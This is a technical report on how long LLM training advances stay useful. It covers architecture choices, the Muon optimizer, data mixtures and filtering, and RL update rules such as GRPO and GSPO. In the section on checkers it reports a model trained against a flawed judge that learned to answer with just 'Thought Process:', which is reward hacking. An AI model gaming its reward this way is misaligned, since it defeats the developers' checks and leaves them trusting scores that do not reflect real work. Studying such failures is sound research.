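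V4.1-Flash also dropped some smaller components. V4 merged neighbouring cache entries in overlapping groups and added information about their positions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes removing both to simplify the design and make training more efficient. V4-Flash trained on its first trillion tokens with ordinary attention before switching to sparse attention, whereas V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start. DeepSeek adopted a memory module called Engram from its earlier research but removed one component because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity in its serving software.

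MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reversed a much larger decision. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models, both from 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache, so long inputs require much less computation. For M2, in October 2025, MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer. Its engineers said the hybrid had matched full attention on common benchmarks in small experiments but was clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning in larger ones. As with the sigmoid result, the usual measurements had missed a specific weakness. The engineers also found that the software for serving linear attention was less mature.

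### AdamW and Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for years, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts the changes to each matrix of weights together. A raw update is often large in a few directions and small in the rest, and Muon makes its size roughly equal in all of them.

Inventors of new optimizers often claim that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the results. They expressed each optimizer's advantage over AdamW as a compute-equivalent gain, measured in training tokens instead of FLOP.

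No optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Many claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with weak baselines. For a model with 0.1 billion weights, correcting only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. The speedup from Muon and similar optimizers shrank as models grew, from up to 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion weights to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was 67.0, against 67.2 for AdamW. Each Muon step also takes up to 10% more computation in a good implementation, which could cancel most of the remaining speedup.

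Wen and colleagues predict from these results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. If this were right, Muon's gain would decline as models grow, and its technical life would already be over for large models.

Yet developers of much larger models have adopted Muon. Moonshot AI used a version of it for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek chose it for V4, citing faster convergence and more stable training. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek found that applying Muon separately to each attention head worked better, and it cites the same finding from the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 developers.

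A developer's choice is not a controlled comparison, and DeepSeek may have valued the stability more than the speed. But V4-Flash's training also differed from Wen and colleagues' experiments in ways that could favour Muon. They suspect that optimizers of its type do better when the model processes more text before each update. The tuned batch size in their experiments was at least 0.4 million tokens, while V4-Flash used 75.5 million for most of its training. Their prediction for 7 billion weights also assumes about 20 tokens per weight, whereas V4-Flash trained on more than 110, even counting the weights of every expert. Wen and colleagues found that Muon-like optimizers gained a larger advantage over AdamW at high ratios of tokens to weights, although another optimizer, Soap, overtook Muon.

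Muon probably does help at large scale, given how widely it has been adopted, but nobody has published a comparison with a fully tuned AdamW at that scale, so its gain there could be anything from a few percent to much more. The prediction that Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights is best treated as a warning about extrapolating from small models.

### Carrying settings over to larger models

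The best learning rate changes as models grow, and testing many values on a huge model takes too much compute, so developers need a way to predict the best one from small models.

Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed, does this by setting how the size of an update depends on the network's width. A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from the n units below it. An optimizer like Adam changes each incoming weight by roughly the learning rate, η, and these changes tend to line up with the signals, so together they shift the unit's output by about η × n. If the developer doubles the width and keeps the same learning rate, each step shifts the output twice as far, and training may become unstable.

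The method compensates for greater width by making the hidden-layer learning rate inversely proportional to the width, with matching rules for the initial weights and the output layer. When the width grows from 512 to 4,096, the hidden-layer learning rate falls to an eighth. The developer can then tune one base learning rate on a narrow model, which is cheaper to train, and use it on a wide one. However, the rule depends on how the optimizer behaves, and width is only one of the things that change between model generations.

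Many developers instead fit a curve to predict the best settings for larger runs. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best settings they found for 12 combinations of model size and data. They checked it for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. That model was only a little more than double the size of the largest one used to fit the formula, so the check provides little evidence about a hundredfold increase in size.

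Their results also qualify the idea that settings expire quickly while procedures last. Most settings hardly needed to change as models grew, and for Muon only the learning rate did. Settings carried over less well between optimizers. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. A setting can therefore remain valid for a long time if the developer keeps the rest of the design the same.

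When DeepSeek switched its optimizer to Muon in V4, it rescaled Muon's updates to a typical size of 0.18, close to that of AdamW's, so that it could reuse the learning rates it had already worked out. V4-Flash and the much larger V4-Pro used the same main optimizer settings except for the peak learning rate, which was 0.00027 for V4-Flash and 0.00020 for V4-Pro.

### Which changes survive

Small, general-purpose components have lasted especially well. V4.1-Flash uses both RMSNorm, from 2019, and SwiGLU, from 2020. They take little compute and don't depend on input length or one company's software, so a developer can redesign the attention layers without changing them. Normalising the signals that attention compares may be another such component. It raised scores at both sizes in the Tencent study, and V4 includes a similar step, so DeepSeek could omit a separate fix that Moonshot had used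 to keep Muon stable.

Broad layouts, such as mixture of experts, also last, although developers keep adjusting what is inside them. Attention designs have changed fastest because the demands on them changed. Even a long-lived component can become a poor fit for new hardware. In its V4 report, DeepSeek suggests replacing SwiGLU with a simpler function because SwiGLU's exponentials and divisions slow down the chips.

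This pattern comes from a biased sample. Technical reports describe a company's final design and rarely list everything it tried, so they can't be used to calculate what fraction of promising changes survive. A component's survival also doesn't prove that it still helps. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that the company kept many tested components to reduce risk, which made the design relatively complex, and that it planned to find out which were essential, so some may have had a gain of 1 for a while before anyone checked.

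Closed laboratories have presumably run far more of these experiments, at larger scale, and their records of failures could save a rival a great deal of compute. But negative results can also go out of date. A laboratory that rejected the original hyper-connections after seeing training collapse would have been right about that version, but it might have missed the constrained version that DeepSeek later used.

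## Data mixtures and data filters across successive models

The architecture tests kept the training data fixed, but developers often change their data from one model to the next. Their two main choices are the filter, which determines which documents they keep, and the mixture, which sets how much of the training text comes from each kind of source, such as web pages, code or textbooks.

These choices can save a good deal of compute. In *Domain2Vec*, Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) changed only the proportions of the parts of the Pile, a public dataset from 2020. Their model reached the same loss on one kind of web text as with the original mixture, using 51.5% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. The Pile's creators had not chosen its proportions for that test, so the comparison favors the new mixture.

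### How developers choose a mixture

Developers can't afford to repeat a large training run with different data, so they usually predict the best mixture from small proxy models, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. They divide the data into domains by source or topic, and often judge each mixture by validation loss, the model's loss on text held back from training.

Two earlier methods established the approach. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) trains one 280-million-parameter proxy model and gives more weight to the domains where the proxy lags furthest behind a reference model. RegMix (Liu et al., 2024) trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression to the results.

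The best data mixture depends on the model's purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of mixtures varied widely from one validation set to another. A company that switches from building a general chatbot to building coding agents may therefore need a new mixture, even if the next model is the same size as the last.

Proxy methods also assume that the best mixture for a small model is the best for a large one. If it isn't, the developer has optimized the mixture for the wrong model size, and last year's mixture may not suit next year's larger model.

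### Evidence that a mixture carries over

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption with two sources: C4, which is general web text, and Knowledge Pile, a more specialised collection. They trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion weights on mixtures ranging from all C4 to all Knowledge Pile, in steps of 20 percentage points. Across 20 validation sets, the rankings of the mixtures hardly changed between the two model sizes, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means identical rankings).

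The test covers a 19-fold increase in model size but compares only six mixtures, so the best share of Knowledge Pile could move from 35% to 45% without changing which of the six came first. The experiment shows that a very bad mixture for a small model is also bad for a larger one, but not that the exact optimum stays the same.

In *MergeMix*, a data mixture found on a model with 8 billion weights also worked on one with 16 billion. This is weaker evidence that mixtures transfer to larger models than those sizes suggest. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 1.4 billion weights for each token, so they do about the same amount of computation per token.

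Shukor and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, offer some theoretical support. They propose two formulas, and in one of them the best mixture changes with scale. The simpler, "additive" formula gives the loss on each domain as

loss = E + (a term that depends only on the mixture) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Increasing N or D lowers the loss by the same amount for every mixture. The mixture with the lowest loss on a small model therefore has the lowest loss at every scale.

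### Evidence that the best mixture shifts

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, argue that training divides a model's limited capacity among the domains in its training data, and that the division changes as the model grows. They trained models of three sizes on one fixed mixture of maths problems and "knowledge" text, such as textbooks and reference works. The improvement from the smallest model to the largest was 4.3 times the improvement from the smallest to the middle one for knowledge, but only 2.4 times for maths. Relative to the first increase in size, the second therefore helped knowledge more than maths.

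They built this interaction into a formula and fitted it to mixture-of-experts models that use 12 million to 150 million weights per token. At each size, they trained on a human-designed reference mixture and on ten variants, each raising or lowering one of five domains by 20%. They varied the data only in mid-training, a late stage in which developers switch to smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. The fitted formula predicts that larger models should get a greater share of knowledge data and smaller shares of maths and code.

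Li and colleagues tested the formula on a model that uses 1.2 billion weights per token, eight times as many as the largest model they used to fit it. The formula's mixture had a weighted score of 0.532 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.526 for the mixture from Shukor and colleagues' approach and 0.514 for a mixture that Li and colleagues optimised on small models and used unchanged.

The lead of 1.8 percentage points over the unchanged mixture is fairly convincing, because the new mixture did better on six benchmarks and was level on the seventh. The lead of 0.6 points over Shukor and colleagues could be chance, because HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, has only 164 coding problems and alone adds a random error of about 0.6 points to the weighted score.

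The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the two mixtures probably differ in other ways. Li and colleagues attribute the unchanged-mixture approach to DoReMi, which chooses proportions by a different method and doesn't adjust them for scale. Their formula recommends less maths data for larger models, yet the adjusted mixture beat the unchanged one on both maths benchmarks.

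Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, ran a cleaner test because they calculated the small-scale and large-scale mixtures from one formula. They trained models with 200 million weights on 8 billion tokens, using 25 mixtures of Wikipedia, GitHub, StackExchange and old books. They then used the fitted formula to calculate the best mixture for that scale and another for 700 million weights and 16 billion tokens. The second mixture gave a lower loss at the larger scale than the first. They got the same result with seven domains when they went from 122 million weights and 10 billion tokens to 1 billion weights and 30 billion tokens.

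In their formula, one part of the loss on a domain comes from competition for the model's capacity. Another part comes from having seen too little of the domain, and it equals

A · (D · h)^(−a)

where h is the domain's share of the training data, so D · h is the number of tokens that the model sees from it. The exponent a measures how quickly extra tokens help, and it differs between domains.

A simple case shows why the best mixture changes with scale. Suppose two domains are equally important and have exponents of 0.3 and 0.5, and consider only this part of the loss. If a 50–50 split is best for a small run, then with 100 times as many tokens the best split is about 66–34 in favour of the first domain, because the model has nearly finished learning what it can from the second domain but still has a lot to learn from the first. If the two exponents were equal, the best split would not change.

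In Dai and Zheng's second experiment, their adjusted mixture only tied at 1 billion weights with one from Shukor and colleagues' additive formula, which gives the same mixture at every scale. Shukor and colleagues had fitted that formula to runs of many sizes, including the target size, so it was based on far more information. But the tie means that a single fixed mixture can do well if its developer has checked it on models of different sizes.

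The two sets of findings are compatible because a good mixture for a small model usually remains reasonable for a larger one, even though the exact optimum changes. In these experiments, a developer who kept the old proportions would have lost a little performance, but the loss can be much larger when one of the datasets is scarce.

### Scarce data and the repetition mismatch

High-quality text is limited, so developers train on it several times. Earlier research by Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes over a dataset are nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, and that further passes help less and less. The number of passes depends on the length of the training run:

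passes = T · h / n

where T is the total number of training tokens, h is the dataset's share of the mixture and n is its size in tokens. If a developer keeps the same share and trains for 16 times as long, the model reads the dataset 16 times as often.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how badly this can mislead small experiments. They mixed WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles with 116.9 million tokens, with a much larger collection of web pages. For each length of training, they tried different shares of WikiText and recorded which gave the lowest loss on held-back Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, the results were as follows, with the passes worked out from the formula:

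| Training tokens | Best share of WikiText | Passes over WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 |

A developer who ran only the shortest experiment would conclude that the model should train on nothing but WikiText. In the full run, that would mean 32 passes over the same articles, when about five worked best. The shortest experiment correctly measured the value of two passes but did not test the effect of 32 passes.

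The developer can fix this by shrinking the datasets by the same factor as the training run. To prepare for a run of 3.74 billion tokens, the developer trains on a sixteenth as many tokens and keeps only a sixteenth of the WikiText articles, about 7.3 million tokens. With a 15% share, the model reads about 35 million tokens of WikiText, which is again 4.8 passes. The factor of 16 cancels in the formula, so each mixture has the same amount of repetition in the small run as in the large one.

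With this correction, the shortest experiment pointed to a WikiText share of 5%, 10 percentage points from the true optimum. Without it, the error was 85 points. When PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts, replaced WikiText, the error was 15 points with the correction and 70 without it.

The correction is useful, but these figures make it look better than it is. In the full run, lowering the WikiText share from 15% to 10% already raised the loss by 0.08, so a developer who followed the advice to use 5% would still have ended up with a higher loss. A careful developer also wouldn't copy the result of one short run. A straight line through the results of the two shortest uncorrected experiments had an error of only 9 points, though those experiments took three times as much training as the single corrected one. With three or four uncorrected experiments, the line was more accurate than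 the corrected method, but each setting tested then required 44% to 94% as many tokens as the full run.

Zhou and colleagues also kept the model the same size in the short and long runs, so their method corrects for the length of training but not for the size of the model. At 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText fell as models grew, from 75% at 30 million weights to 35% at 124 million, 20% at 345 million, and 15% for the two largest models. Small models gained from up to 24 passes over the articles, whereas the large ones needed only about five. A proxy with 124 million weights would have given more than twice the best share for the largest model, even if the proxy had trained on every token in the full run.

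This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues saw so little change between model sizes. C4 and Knowledge Pile are very large, so training probably repeated little or none of the text. Developers face the mismatch mainly with their smallest and best datasets, which they most want to use well.

### Learning rates in proxy experiments

A proxy experiment can rank datasets wrongly even when no data is repeated, because different datasets work best with different learning rates. Researchers usually train every proxy model with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but in the large run the developer tunes the settings for the chosen dataset.

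*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did when the rate was slightly higher.

One recommendation is to train the proxy models with a learning rate too low to be practical for a real model. The effect of one training step on the validation loss has one term proportional to the learning rate η and another proportional to η². The first term depends on whether the dataset pushes the model in a direction that helps on the validation text. The second depends on the curvature of the loss and can reverse the ranking of datasets. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces the first term to a tenth and the second to a hundredth, so the first term dominates the comparison.

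Wang and colleagues compared 23 ways of preparing training data, first on small proxy models with 125 million weights and then on models with 1 billion weights, which they tuned separately for each dataset. With a standard learning rate of 0.0003, the proxies ranked many of the datasets in the wrong order. With a rate 30 or 300 times lower (the paper gives two different values), the rank correlation between the small and large models rose above 0.95. The large models were only eight times the size of the proxies, so the result is weak evidence about much larger jumps in size.

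A laboratory's old ranking of datasets may therefore have been wrong from the start. A rival who obtained the ranking would need to know how the laboratory trained its proxy models before relying on it.

### When a filter stops helping

Most web text is repetitive, badly extracted or poor, and developers usually discard the great majority of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when a developer has plenty of compute and limited text. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and made five filtered versions of the sample.

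| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many duplicated passages | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best of those, after removing duplicates | 2.1% |

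They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on each version for up to hundreds of passes, and measured their average loss on three cleaner datasets. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. For models with 330 million weights or more, it eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. For the smallest model, it showed no sign of overtaking any filtered version except the most strictly filtered one.

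The advantage of a filter depends on how much of the good text a model has already trained on. A short training run covers only part of the available text, so it makes sense to use the best part. Late in a long training run, the model has trained on the good text many times and learns little from another pass, so even new text of poor quality may teach it more.

Poor text also seems to do large models little harm. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with shuffled words to the sample. This eventually improved the results for a model with 330 million weights, except with the largest amount of shuffled text, where training was too short to tell. Words that appear together still carry some information about their subject, even out of order. Fluent but false text would be more dangerous, but in a small check of pages related to exam questions, more than ten times as many supported the correct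 answer as contradicted it.

The compute needed to make filtering unnecessary grows faster than the amount of text. For a model with 1 billion weights, training on unfiltered text overtook training on RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. So 15 times as much text required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes.

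Mohri and colleagues project from these results that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which covers Common Crawl up to 2023, using no filter would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. The best estimate they cite for today's largest pretraining runs is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, so filters are not obsolete for today's models. At the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates, developers would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in a little over five years. Mohri and colleagues also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a tenth of the compute needed.

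The projection is uncertain because it extends results from at most 10 billion tokens of text to a pool 24,000 times larger. Mohri and colleagues made it in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per weight and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Both gave roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, but by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the first model would have about 17 trillion weights and the second about 170 trillion.

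The experiments also left out several things that leading developers use, including mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text and post-training. If a developer can generate large amounts of good synthetic text, it will take longer to run out of good text, and filters may remain useful for longer.

As compute grows, the best filter is likely to become looser long before developers stop filtering altogether. Goyal and colleagues found in 2024 that developers training models on images and text should filter less aggressively when they have more compute. The gain from a strict threshold shrinks with compute and can eventually fall below 1. A developer who copied the threshold from a much smaller model would discard text that the new model could use.

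### What developers can reuse

A list of proportions soon goes out of date because the best mixture depends on the size of the model, the length of training, the amount of text in each dataset and the purpose of the model. The list is also much less useful outside the laboratory that made it. Suppose a rival learned that the best share for WikiText was 15%, but had ten times as much text of that quality. If it copied the figure, it would make less than half a pass over that text, when it could have used far more of it.

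Some settings last longer if the developer records them in a different form. In Zhou and colleagues' results for the largest model, the best share of WikiText fell from 100% to 15%, but the best number of passes rose only from about two to about five. A rule of roughly two to five passes would have been much more useful to that developer than any of the percentages, although it would have failed for the smallest models.

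Methods for finding a data mixture have stayed useful longer than the mixtures themselves. In a 2026 test by Li and colleagues, the approach they attribute to DoReMi (2023) still beat a human-designed mixture by 1.8 points, even though they had searched for the best human design on the large model itself. Their newer method beat that approach by another 1.8 points.

Finding a good data mixture also takes less compute than it used to. *MergeMix* describes a method that trains one specialist model for each domain, all from the same starting weights, and then averages their weights in different proportions. An average with 70% of the maths model and 30% of the code model serves as a proxy for a model trained on that mixture. The search took 20 billion training tokens, compared with 2 trillion for ten full trials. The averaging works because the specialists train only briefly and stay close to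 their common starting point, so the method suits mid-training better than pretraining. A developer who had kept an older search method secret could still use it to find good mixtures, but rivals could find them with much less compute.

A cleaned dataset stores the results of an algorithmic insight, though it isn't itself an insight in the sense used here, and it can remain useful for many years. Researchers in 2026 were still running experiments on WikiText, which is nearly ten years old, and on the Pile. These research uses don't show that a leading developer would still train a product on either dataset.

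Strict filtering shortens a dataset's useful life because it leaves so little text. The DCLM-Baseline filter kept about 3.8 trillion tokens from the full pool. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, which would have required about 12 passes over that dataset if the company had used nothing else. A developer can avoid this by keeping the unfiltered text and each document's quality score. It can then loosen the threshold for the next model without rescoring the documents.

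Closed laboratories may have found mixtures that hold up better than the public ones, because they can test on much larger models. Zhou and colleagues' longest run with their largest model used about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest runs today use about 20 million times more. A laboratory with records from several generations of large models could also see how its best proportions changed each time.

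## Reinforcement-learning methods, training infrastructure and agent scaffolds

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to turn a base model into one that reasons at length and carries out tasks. The compute they use for it has grown very quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of that model's pretraining compute, and that OpenAI used over ten times as much for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Reinforcement-learning techniques therefore have to work at a much larger scale with almost every new model.

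### One loop of training

The developer gives the model a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and the model makes several attempts at it. A checker scores each attempt, often with just 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An update rule adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. The software repeats this with the adjusted model, thousands of times in a large run.

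To train a model with reinforcement learning, a developer needs an update rule, a supply of tasks with checkers, and software that generates attempts and trains on them across many chips. An agent, which uses tools over many steps, also needs a scaffold.

### How the update rule changed

Most current rules descend from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. For each token in an attempt, PPO uses a ratio:

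r = (the token's probability under the current weights) / (its probability under the weights that produced the attempt)

The rule multiplies r by the attempt's advantage, which is how much better the attempt scored than expected, and adjusts the weights to increase the product. To stop one batch of attempts from changing the model too much, PPO uses clipping, so pushing r more than a set distance from 1, often 0.2, doesn't increase the product any further.

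PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected score, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, removes this expense. The model attempts each task several times, and

advantage = (score − the group's mean score) / (the standard deviation of the group's scores)

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

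DeepSeek published GRPO, but outsiders who used it did not get the same results. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that a plain GRPO run on Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024, a maths competition. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its report. With four fixes of their own, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

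In one fix, the team raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% never reaches the limit. Unlikely tokens therefore gained probability slowly, and the model's attempts became nearly identical. In another fix, the team kept sampling until each batch contained only groups with both right and wrong attempts. When the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

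The other two fixes concern long answers. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer first, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. The developers had also been penalising answers that hit the length limit, even when the reasoning was sound. These problems matter little when answers are short, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens. The team added the fixes one after another, and each raised the score by 1 to 8 points. The gain from each fix might have been different if the team had added them in another order.

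A more serious fault appeared with mixture-of-experts models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that training with GRPO could destroy a large model's abilities, and that going back to an earlier copy and changing the settings did not help. They blame the ratio r, which is meant to correct for slightly older weights having produced the attempt. Such a correction works only as an average over many samples, but GRPO applies it to one token at a time, which adds noise that builds up over long answers.

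Mixture-of-experts models make the noise worse. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update. As *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) explains, a token that switches experts can get a very different probability even if the model's overall behaviour has hardly changed. Alibaba's engineers first used "routing replay", which records the experts that the old weights chose and forces the new weights to use them too. This takes extra memory and communication. Their new rule, GSPO, instead uses one ratio for the whole answer:

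s = (the answer's probability under the current weights / its probability under the old weights)^(1/number of tokens)

If one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes a hundred times less likely, its own ratio falls to 0.01, but s, the geometric mean of all the token ratios, falls only to about 0.995. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO trained stably without routing replay and learned faster than GRPO did with routing replay. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

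A year later, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) still gives mixture-of-experts stability as the reason for choosing GSPO. GSPO had made routing replay unnecessary for stability, but *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another use for it. Its method makes the model try additional experts while it generates attempts, then replays the same expert choices during training.

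Truncated importance sampling corrects for a mismatch between two programs. Developers usually generate attempts with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can give very different probabilities for the same token from the same weights. For some tokens, one gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. The update rule then treats the attempts as the current model's own, though in effect a slightly different model generated them. The correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped so that no single token dominates. The mismatch appeared in an ordinary dense model, so it doesn't depend on mixture of experts.

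| Update rule | Main fault it fixed | Where the fault came from |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (2017) | Updates that changed the model too much | Reinforcement learning in general |
| GRPO (2024) | The cost of a second large network | Very large models |
| DAPO (2025) | Loss of variety, wasted batches, poor handling of long answers | Partly long reasoning |
| GSPO (2025) | Noisy ratios for single tokens | Long answers and mixture of experts |
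| Truncated importance sampling (2025) | Mismatched probabilities | Separate programs for generation and training |

GRPO's basic idea, comparing each attempt with the average for its group, has outlasted most of its details. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommended in October 2025 keeps this comparison but replaces the original clipping, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group, and omits the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A competitor who had stolen GRPO in early 2024 would still have a useful idea but would need several later corrections to train a large reasoning model with it.

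### Ceilings and speed

In pretraining, loss keeps falling slowly as compute grows. In reinforcement learning, the score on a fixed set of tasks eventually levels off, so a technique can help in two ways: by raising the level at which that happens or by getting the model there sooner. Khatri and colleagues separated the two by fitting this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on that share, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a dense model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 53,000 maths problems. They measured progress on 1,000 held-out problems. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

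| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO, or a similar rule called CISPO, in place of DAPO's rule | Much higher | CISPO also learns faster in the final recipe |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
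| Updating the generating model continuously | Little change | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalising advantages | Little change | Little change |

A higher ceiling is hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain because the gain depends on the score at which it is measured. Without the more precise arithmetic, the fitted curve never rises above 0.52. On that curve, no amount of compute would bring the old method to 0.55, so the gain is infinite at that score but finite at 0.40.

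The effects in the table also depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, nearly every version reached about the same ceiling. The precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, although it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Returning to DAPO's rule mostly made training slower, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. If M stayed the same, getting 90% of the way to the ceiling would take about 16% more compute. An engineer who tested DAPO's rule only in the final recipe would have thought the choice fairly minor, although it seemed decisive in the original recipe.

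Small runs can also be misleading. Runs with small batches did better at first but worse later, and their scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising. To avoid choosing methods that only do well early, Khatri and colleagues fit the curve to the early part of a run and extend it. They predicted the second half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from the first half, and the last two-thirds of a 45,000-GPU-hour run on the mixture-of-experts model from the first third. Both runs followed the predictions closely.

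These predictions cover later parts of the same run. A developer who changes the base model has to fit a new curve, and Khatri and colleagues leave for later work how the curve depends on model size and pretraining. As with data mixtures, the developer can reuse the procedure but not the fitted values.

### Tasks and checkers

A set of training tasks becomes less useful as models improve, because a model learns from a group of attempts at a task only if some are correct and some are wrong. With 16 independent attempts at a task that the model gets right half the time, almost every group is mixed. At a success rate of 90%, all 16 attempts are correct in about 19% of groups, and at a success rate of 99%, this rises to about 85%. The developer can filter out tasks that have become too easy, as Khatri and colleagues do once the success rate reaches 90%, but will eventually need harder ones.

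Checkers can also stop working. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of how checkers go wrong. Programs that compare a maths answer with an answer key tend to reject correct answers in unexpected formats. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Software tests, by contrast, tend to accept faulty programs. Language models acting as judges can accept almost anything, including an answer that is just a colon.

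Random grading mistakes mostly slow learning. Mistakes that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one experiment with a flawed judge, 94% of the trained model's answers ended up as the words "Thought Process:". Stronger models also make errors that are harder to detect. In another study, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. A checker that was good enough for one generation of models may therefore fail on the next.

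There is little public evidence on how long collections of tasks and checkers stay useful, because the most valuable ones, especially for agents, belong to companies that don't release them.

### Random rewards and the base model

A method can also fail to carry over because its success depended on the model its inventors used. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, using GRPO with progressively worse rewards, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model had scored 49.4% on this test before the training.

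| What the model was rewarded for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with its own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Certain wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three-quarters as much improvement as correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. The other Qwen models improved with most of the faulty rewards, but models from the Llama and Olmo families generally did not, and some got worse. Other researchers had recently published two methods that need very few correct answers or none, and these showed the same pattern.

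Shao and colleagues suggest that training mainly brought out a habit the Qwen model already had. The model often tackled maths problems by writing Python code, which it could not run. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. During training with faulty rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. According to a revised version of the paper, even random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, because clipping holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones.

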